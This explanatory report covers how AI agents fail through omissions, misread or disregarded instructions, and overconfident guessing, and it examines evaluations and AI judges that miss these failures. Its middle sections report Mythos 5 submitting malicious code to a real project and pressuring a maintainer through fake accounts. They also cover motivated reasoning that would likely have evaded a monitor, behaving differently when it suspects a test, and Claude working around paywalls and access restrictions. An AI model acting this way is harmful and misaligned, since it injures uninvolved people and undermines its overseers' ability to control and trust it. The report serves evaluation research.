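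How often an agent fails depends heavily on its scaffold. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 18% to 84% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and its unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8. The switch changed both the tools and the handling of context, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

Agents also stop early on open-ended work, where a score can keep improving. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), 66% of 665 runs on research-engineering tasks ended because the agent stopped, usually just after handing in work. When the same model had a similar score on the same task and kept going, it gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average. Stopping was often a poor decision, but it wasn't strictly an omission, because these tasks had no defined endpoint.

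Two agents that leave the same step undone may need different remedies. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out who will pay for a walker and ordering it. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared the case finished, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. A higher limit might help the model Inkling, which reached it in 54% of its runs, but probably wouldn't help Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached it in none of its 87 incomplete runs.

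Many of those agents may have stopped because they didn't know what else to do. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. This suggests the models could carry out most steps but hadn't found them. But an agent with a route can also see how much work remains, so the route could have reduced premature stopping as well as poor planning.

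The earlier two-agent calculation assumed that a checker would get 80% of omissions repaired. That figure could be about right for an agent that loses track of requirements but far too high for one that runs out of actions.

### Judges that miss what is missing

AI judges are much better at spotting errors than omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed this by giving models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, then asking what was missing. The models are all old now, and the best averaged 71% on a score that penalizes both missed items and false ones. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong into poems, three models found them almost perfectly.

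Marking each gap with a placeholder greatly improved the results. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. The improvement is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

An evaluator has a harder job because it has no complete copy to compare against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested judges on clinical notes of the kind that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. The researchers needed notes with known omissions. They couldn't use existing notes because all 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed materially from their transcripts.

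A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the corresponding note was repaired until it covered the facts. One fact was then removed from the note, and a panel of models verified the removal. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 71 passed. The rest failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 clean notes.

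Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge rated a flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so that chance is 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Real evaluators see only one version of a note. In that setting, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones, too small a difference to be useful in practice. Telling judges to look for missing information and answer yes or no raised detection to 40 to 42%, but they also flagged 32% of clean notes.

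Detection improved when the judge had to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The best method did this in a single prompt that let the model reason. It caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6.2% of clean notes. A more expensive method, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, caught 24.6% and falsely flagged 2.7%, and it could identify the missing fact. When the note restated the removed fact under another heading, the best method caught only 7% of omissions.

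The gap between detection of additions and detection of omissions also appeared with a second family of judge models. More reasoning improved detection of both kinds of error but did not close the gap. However, the omissions were artificial, and no independent clinician had labeled them as documentation failures.

People don't seem to have the same trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists readily noticed incomplete answers about their own papers. One called an answer on testing a microphone array "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test. An author already knows what the answer should include,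 and a list of facts gives a judge roughly the same knowledge.

### How missed omissions distort a forecast

Suppose a judge with the best method's 36.9% detection rate reviews the runs of agents A and B from the earlier calculation. Suppose it also catches 80% of their other failures (a made-up figure) and raises no false alarms.

| Per 100 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True failures | 20 | 20 |
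| True omissions | 14 | 3 |
| Failures the judge finds | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| Omissions the judge finds | 5.2 | 1.1 |

The judge's counts make both agents look better than they are. They also make A look more accurate than B, although the two fail equally often, and they lower omissions from 70% to 52% of A's failures. If a longer job triples omissions and changes nothing else, A will fail in 48 of 100 runs, but a forecast from the judge's counts predicts about 20. If the same judge grades the new job, it will also find about 20 failures, so the forecast will seem correct.

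AI judges can also inflate scores for following instructions. In an experiment that Kutomanov reviews, an AI judge put full compliance with ten simultaneous instructions at 65.7%, while a program put it at 21.3%.

A program avoids this problem only for the things it checks. In Vasudevan and colleagues' study, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but in 164 of them the agent acted without a permission it needed. Across the benchmark, most of these lapses involved the patient's consent. A check on whether the walker had been ordered would have passed those runs.

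A forecaster could try to correct the counts by planting known omissions, measuring the share that the judge finds, and dividing the counts by that share. For A, 5.2 / 0.369 gives the true 14. But the judge may find real omissions at a different rate from planted ones. When Fox and colleagues ran their best method on notes from commercial scribes, with the threshold unchanged, it flagged 85.1% of notes with a verified omission and 44.2% of notes that an earlier review had cleared. With a stricter threshold, the figures were 32.2% and 5.2%. A forecaster would therefore need people to check a sample of each agent's real runs, including runs that the judge had passed, against a list of the task's requirements.

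## Misread instructions and disregarded instructions

In some failed runs, the agent carries out every step competently but produces something the shop didn't want, or uses a method the shop had ruled out. The instruction may have been unclear, the agent may have misread a clear one, or it may have understood the instruction and done something else. The trajectory can look much the same in all three cases.

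### One refund, three explanations

A customer returns two $60 lamps from a single order to an online shop. The shop's agent can pay small refunds itself but needs a manager's approval for large ones. It asks for approval, gets no reply, then makes two payments of $60.

Suppose the shop's rule is "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval." The rule is ambiguous because sensible employees could disagree about whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole order. The agent picked one of these two fair readings. Its request for approval suggests that it had noticed the other, but it may only have been careful.

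Suppose the rule is "If the refunds on one order add up to more than $100, get a manager's approval first." This clearly applies the limit to the order's total refunds. If the agent still thinks the limit applies to each refund separately, it has misread a clear instruction.

Under the same clear rule, the agent may instead have worked out that $120 was over the limit and split the refund because nobody answered. That is a violation, a departure from a rule the agent has read and can state correctly. Reason's definition for people also requires the departure to be deliberate. The definition for agents drops that condition because a model's purpose is hard to establish, so calling something a violation doesn't explain why the agent did it.

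### Three tests

Sometimes the agent writes down its reason for splitting the payment. When it doesn't, or when the reason looks doubtful, an investigator can run tests.

The simplest test is to restate the rule so that it has only one possible meaning, then rerun the same request several times. If the agent's behavior no longer varies between runs, the problem was probably in the wording or in the agent's reading of it. To find out which, the investigator can show the original rule to a few people who don't know what the agent did. If they disagree about what it requires, the rule was ambiguous.

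Another test is to pause a copy of the run just before the payment and ask the agent whether this refund needs approval. An agent that misread the rule should answer no, and one that understood the rule but is about to disregard it should answer yes. But the question draws attention to the rule, so an agent that had lost track of it could also answer yes.

A replay avoids that problem because it doesn't ask the agent anything. The investigator restarts the run from the same point, adds the disputed fact to the agent's records (here, that the two payments count as one refund of $120), and lets the agent continue with a simulated payment system. Repeated replays with and without the fact show whether it changes what the agent does.

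| Explanation | Answer when asked about approval | Replay with the rule and total made explicit | Change that should make it more common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous rule | Follows either reading | Splitting stops | Vaguer instructions |
| Misread rule | "Not needed" | Splitting mostly stops | Longer or more complicated instructions |
| Violation | "Needed" | Splitting continues | Slow or blocked approvals |

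The last column is a prediction based on the causes, and it needs testing. If it is right, the difference between misreadings and violations matters a good deal. For example, two agents might each fail 20 times in 100 runs, one through 16 misreadings and 4 violations and the other through 4 misreadings and 16 violations. Clearer wording that prevents 90% of misreadings would reduce their failures to 5.6 and 16.4. If managers instead became slower to reply and violations doubled, the agents would fail 24 and 36 times.

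### When agents ask

An agent with an ambiguous instruction can also ask what it means. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested this by removing details from reports of software bugs. Some agents had only the shortened report, while others could question a simulated user who had the full one. Agents that asked questions got useful details and fixed more bugs, but agents seldom asked unless their instructions encouraged it, and they had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones.

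Because of that last difficulty, an error profile that counts failures to ask should include how often the agent asks questions on both incomplete and complete requests. An agent that asks questions on 90% of incomplete requests and 85% of complete ones hardly distinguishes between them, though the first rate alone would make it look careful. Telling this agent to ask less often will probably eliminate many of the useful questions too.

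Asking the right question is a further skill. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems with exactly one necessary fact missing and had them choose the question that would supply it. The models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They could fail to find the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. Accuracy on complete requests therefore doesn't fully predict how a model will handle incomplete ones, which leaves room for error profiles to improve the prediction.

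Agents often guess correctly what an instruction means. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. But when the model or the wording changed, performance was twice as likely to get worse if the instructions left requirements out. A shop with a vague refund rule may have had no trouble so far only because its current model happens to interpret the rule as the shop does.

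All three experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more likely to ask for clarification. The experiments also gave the models little reason to break a rule they had understood, so they provide evidence about ambiguity and misreading but not about violations.

### Sixteen clarifications

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated a much more serious case. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, a security exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. This was the worst of several such runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)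 reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

At first this looks like a misreading, because Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were simulated characters in the exercise. The instructions may also have been ambiguous. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as intended) needed to be told explicitly not to manipulate people. AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it said this pushed the models toward more transgressive approaches.

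Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the run to find out. They started each replay just before the model submitted the malicious code, using the scaffold's summary of the run so far. In every replay they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the exercise and outside its scope, and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked copies of the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

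After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to state that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. Continuing includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.

If a false belief about the maintainer had been driving the attack, correcting it should have made attacks less common. It did not, which is strong evidence against a simple misreading, at least in this run. Ambiguity is also an unlikely cause of the attacks in the replays with many clarifications, because the model could correctly state what the scope ruled out, so those attacks were violations by the definition above.

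Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear for three models, all from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). The number of models judged to have attacked knowingly therefore depends on which question is asked.

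### What the replays leave open

A model can commit a violation in this sense without deliberately deciding to do harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have used information it could state when asked. If so, a reminder at the moment of action might help even though more background information did not.

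Järviniemi and colleagues favor another explanation, motivated reasoning. They think the model's conclusions depended partly on whether those conclusions would let it finish the task. As evidence, they identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification in Mythos 5's answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one common example, the model treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use them too. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

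The researchers also repeated their questions after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. The longer Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. An AI judge reviewed what the model had seen in the meantime and found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a connection in 1.

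If motivated reasoning is the right explanation, the misreading resulted from the attack rather than causing it. Someone who built an error profile from trajectories and trusted the model's stated reasoning would then wrongly label the failure a misread instruction and expect clarification to fix it. AI monitors can make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified.

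A third explanation is that the model may have given more weight to the plan it had written in the summary than to the facts that conflicted with it. Even with the clarifications, the summary's list of next steps still included the attack route, though with a note that it wouldn't lead to the data.

Another set of replays fits that explanation fairly well. The researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section that told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. The model then attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from all 25. With so few replays, the 95% interval for the lower rate runs from about 4% to 30%, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Three attacks despite a direct order are still alarming. For forecasting, though, the result means that "clarification" covers two changes with very different effects. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack prevented most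 of its attacks, while correcting the facts alone made no measurable difference. An owner who had tested only the factual corrections would wrongly conclude that no instruction could help.

### Restrictions on ordinary websites

Security exercises are unusual work, and these replays all continued one run. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has since described cases in more ordinary settings, on real websites. They include Claude submitting a sensitive form it should have left alone and accessing data that was meant to require a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents and judges their real-world impact minimal.

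A Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), notes that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task in the way it had been given and went around a restriction instead of stopping. The tasks included web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. This behavior resembles that of the agent that splits a refund when no manager replies, and it is what one would expect if agents break rules more often when they cannot finish a task in the permitted way.

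But these may not all have been violations. According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks that some failures might not have happened if the tasks had spelled out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. When a website charges for data, an agent may have no instruction to respect that barrier and could treat it as a technical fault to work around. To tell which cases were violations, someone would have to replay each one with the restriction explained, then again with the workaround forbidden, as AISI did for Mythos 5.

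In security tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, the testers' instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that acted on those instructions had not misread anything, at least at first. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning biased toward concluding that its targets were simulated. A false instruction and a model's excessive willingness to keep believing it can both contribute to the same failure.

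### Whether these records predict behavior in use

The cases on ordinary websites suggest that the tendency isn't confined to security exercises. They don't show how often it occurs, because a list of incidents leaves out the times Claude met a restriction and stopped.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured rates in a larger test of eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a defined target, and they counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside that target. When a model did not complete an attack, they also recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

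| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
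| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows bear most directly on whether kinds of error add anything to a failure rate. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical. One would therefore expect GPT-5.5 to attack more often where attacking was easier, and Opus 5.5 to go on refusing. Järviniemi and colleagues infer much the same about the models that cited practical barriers. A fair test would be to make the attack easier and rerun those two models, but nobody has reported doing so. OpenAI's later and more capable models did attack more, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports. That is consistent with the inference but doesn't confirm it, since a new model can differ from its predecessor in many ways besides ability. The reasons for holding back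 also come from the models' own reasoning, which the Mythos 5 replays give cause not to take at face value.

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, and they also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

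The disagreement matters because the two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the others. Its measured attack rate is 3%. If it never suspected a test in real use and the work was otherwise the same, it would attack in 10% of runs. But if better training explains the whole improvement, the right forecast is 3%.

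A model's suspicion that its actions have no real effects could instead raise its attack rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was at stake. If so, its 32% attack rate would overstate what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 made such statements in fewer than 10% of its runs, which makes its 60% rate easier to interpret, though only for similar exercises. Astra's attacks still went beyond the scope it had been given, and Mythos 5 has already been wrong about which targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation.

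For these reasons, a bad record is more informative than a clean one from a model that often suspects it is being tested. The shop could learn more about its own agent by running it in a realistic copy of the refund system, without telling the agent it is a test. It could slow down approvals there and count how often the agent waits, asks again or splits the payment.

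## Overconfident guesses

An agent can understand its instructions, follow every rule and still refund the wrong order because it guessed which one the customer meant. The guess is overconfident if the agent's confidence is higher than the guess's chance of being right. If three orders are equally likely, 33% confidence is reasonable and 90% is overconfident, even if the guess turns out to be right. Showing that an agent is overconfident therefore takes many answers, with a stated confidence for each.

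### Ten answers

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose an agent answers ten questions about orders. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and four of them are right. It gives the other five with 70% confidence, and two are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, applies it to agents' runs in this form:

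ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The gaps here are 10 and 30 percentage points, and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.50, for a Brier score of 0.25. Lower is better on both measures.

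AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. If low confidence counts as high risk, the agent's confidence has an AUROC of 0.71.

Now suppose another agent also gets six of the ten right but states 60% confidence every time.

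| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong answers found by checking the five riskiest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% or 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 3 of 4 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 2 of 4, on average |
| 90% corrected to 80%, 70% corrected to 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3 of 4 |

The agent that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly better Brier score than the overconfident agent. But its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check, because it is the same for good and bad answers.

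The overconfident agent's numbers are wrong but still useful. The last row replaces each stated confidence with the actual accuracy of its group, which removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A real correction would have to be estimated from earlier answers, so it wouldn't fit this well. This kind of correction can't help the agent that always states 60%, because that agent doesn't rank its answers.

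A model can be well calibrated and still give bad answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence.

### Wrong guesses, lucky guesses and abstentions

When a customer gives no order number and three orders fit the request, the agent can abstain, which means passing the request to a person instead of choosing. If it picks an order without evidence, it makes either a lucky guess or a wrong guess.

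A confident error is any wrong answer given with high confidence, and it is not always a guess. If an agent looks up a delivery date in a shop's database and is 95% sure of it, but the database is wrong, the agent has made a confident error based on good evidence. Even a perfectly calibrated agent should get about one in twenty of its 95%-confidence answers wrong.

An error profile counts wrong guesses but leaves out lucky ones, which can distort a forecast. Agent B from the earlier calculation failed through guessing in 14 of 100 runs. If each guess was among three equally likely orders, B would have guessed about 21 times and been right about seven times. On a new job where ten orders usually fit, the same 21 guesses would produce about 19 failures. B would appear to be guessing more often, when its guesses were only less likely to be right.

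### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose two agents each handle 100 refund requests for a shop and get 70 right. The careful agent abstains on 20 and gets 10 wrong, while the other never abstains and gets 30 wrong. If an abstention costs the shop $5 in staff time and a wrong refund costs $40, the careful agent costs 20 × $5 + 10 × $40 = $500, and the other costs 30 × $40 = $1,200.

It is a little unfair to assume that none of the 20 extra guesses was right. If 5 had been right, the guessing agent would have had 75% accuracy and cost $1,000. It would have scored higher on accuracy than the careful agent but still cost twice as much. At these prices, a guess is worth making only if it has more than an 87.5% chance of being right, because at 87.5% the expected loss (0.125 × $40) equals the $5 cost of abstaining.

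Real models differ this much. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test of factual knowledge, also separates wrong answers from abstentions. Its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, which include partial answers and abstentions. These two measures together show roughly how often each model was wrong. The last column applies the shop's prices and treats partial answers as abstentions.

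| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Cost per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | $1,300 |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | $3,005 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience | 59% | 5% | 36% | $380 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% | $930 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer is less than about one and a half times as bad as an abstention, and Carbon is better above that threshold.

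Declining to answer when unsure is not enough by itself to give a model a top net score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

Models have improved a lot on this test. When the original version came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

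### Why scoring rewards guessing

OpenAI's comparison accompanied a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models learn to produce plausible falsehoods in early training and keep doing so because of how developers test them.

In pretraining, the early stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The argument uses such a model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. If this classifier often confuses valid statements with false ones, the model must be giving false statements too much probability, and so it will sometimes produce them. The model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, apart from some terms that are usually small.

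A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links people to their birthdays. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how often the model will face one it has never seen. If that share is 20%, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

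Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but accuracy scores reward guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, while a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains whenever it is unsure. Developers who pick the model with the best scores will tend to pick the one that guesses.

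In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is very small. On SWE-bench, a software repair test among the ten, an agent that admits it can't fix a bug gets zero, the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

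p > L / (1 + L)

In the shop, a correct refund saves $5 compared with abstaining and a wrong one costs $35 more than abstaining, so L is 7 and the threshold is again 87.5%.

The argument proves that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that they cause most of it. Still, an experiment in the 2026 paper shows how strongly instructions can affect guessing. It gave two models 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

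| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

One model looks careful and the other reckless without the note, but they are hard to tell apart with it. A buyer who had measured GPT-5-mini's errors under one instruction would have badly misjudged its errors under the other.

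The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini chose sensibly which questions to skip. Without the note, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. The note led it to answer about another 62% of the test's questions, but its overall accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the additional guesses were right.

Models adjust less well when errors are heavily penalized. Four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) mostly abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when that penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

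### Agents that predict their own success

A coding agent makes many decisions where a SimpleQA answer takes one, so its confidence has to cover the whole run. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how such runs will end. Three models each attempted 100 software tasks, and other agents built on the same model then estimated the probability of success.

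Some of these agents made their estimate before the run, when they could read the code but not change or execute it. Some judged partial runs, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Others reviewed the finished fix, and the rest had to look for bugs in it before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
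| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average in the table is far too high. Gemini's reviewers predicted 77% success for fixes that worked 22% of the time. Gemini's estimates before the run averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

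Seeing the finished fix didn't help the agents tell good fixes from bad ones. All three models ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the run than after it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance beforehand because the fix depended on an exact name that it couldn't confirm. After the run, a reviewer saw a tidy fix and gave it 82%, but the fix failed.

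Agents' estimates of their chance of success mostly fell during a run, whether or not the run succeeded. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded, so a developer who stopped runs when Claude's confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini was the exception, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

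Asking for bugs lowered the estimates, but how much this helped depended on the model. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the fix worked (11 points) or failed (12 points). The developer could have achieved this general drop in confidence without a bug search, by rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to match past results. Rescaling brought the ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But rescaling can't improve the ranking, so most of the rescaled estimates would probably be close to 35%, much like those of the agent that always states 60%.

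When the reviewer hunted for bugs, Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working fixes and 18 for failed ones, while Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The bug search seems to have helped identify bad fixes, although neither difference was statistically significant. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that failed an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25%. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

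Suppose a developer sends a fix to a person only when the estimate is below 70%. With ordinary reviews, 72% of the failed fixes would have gone through unchecked, compared with 45% with the bug search.

The ranking can improve even as the estimates become more overconfident. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the run, its overconfidence grew to 44 points, the worst of any method for that model, but its AUROC rose to 0.68, the best. The overconfident agent in the ten-answer example shows the same pattern. This is only one result among several combinations, though, and the same method left Gemini's AUROC at 0.51.

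These models are now about a year old, and the study covered only coding. Each model also attempted each task only once, so an AUROC of 0.64 may show only that an agent can recognize a hard task, which is almost all that an estimate made before the run could show.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with some experiments of its own, shows that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per run, states 90% confidence in each and gets each right 90% of the time. The share of its runs without errors still depends on how the errors are distributed: 35% if they are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same 10% of runs, and zero if no two fall in the same run.

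The survey's experiments followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. For example, an agent might always state 60% confidence, while 75% of the runs it judges early succeed and only 45% of those it judges late do. With equal numbers of early and late judgments, its average confidence matches its overall success rate, but it is overconfident late in a run, when a person would most need a warning.

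An answer that changes on a second attempt may be a better warning of error than stated confidence. In 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%. About four in five of the answers it withheld were wrong. For the other three models, the share was between two thirds and four fifths. The method would be harder to use on long runs, because repeating a run is expensive and two different fixes can both be correct.

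### Guessing where information is missing

In runs that Roig read by hand, IBM's Granite 4 Small had to find a figure in a database with four tables. It had a tool that listed the tables and their columns, but it usually started by guessing the names. For instance, it would query a table called "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders". The database returned an error, and in 13 of 30 runs the model then looked up the right names and finished the task. In the failed runs, it kept guessing column names, or it dropped the requirement to count only one region and reported the total for all of them.

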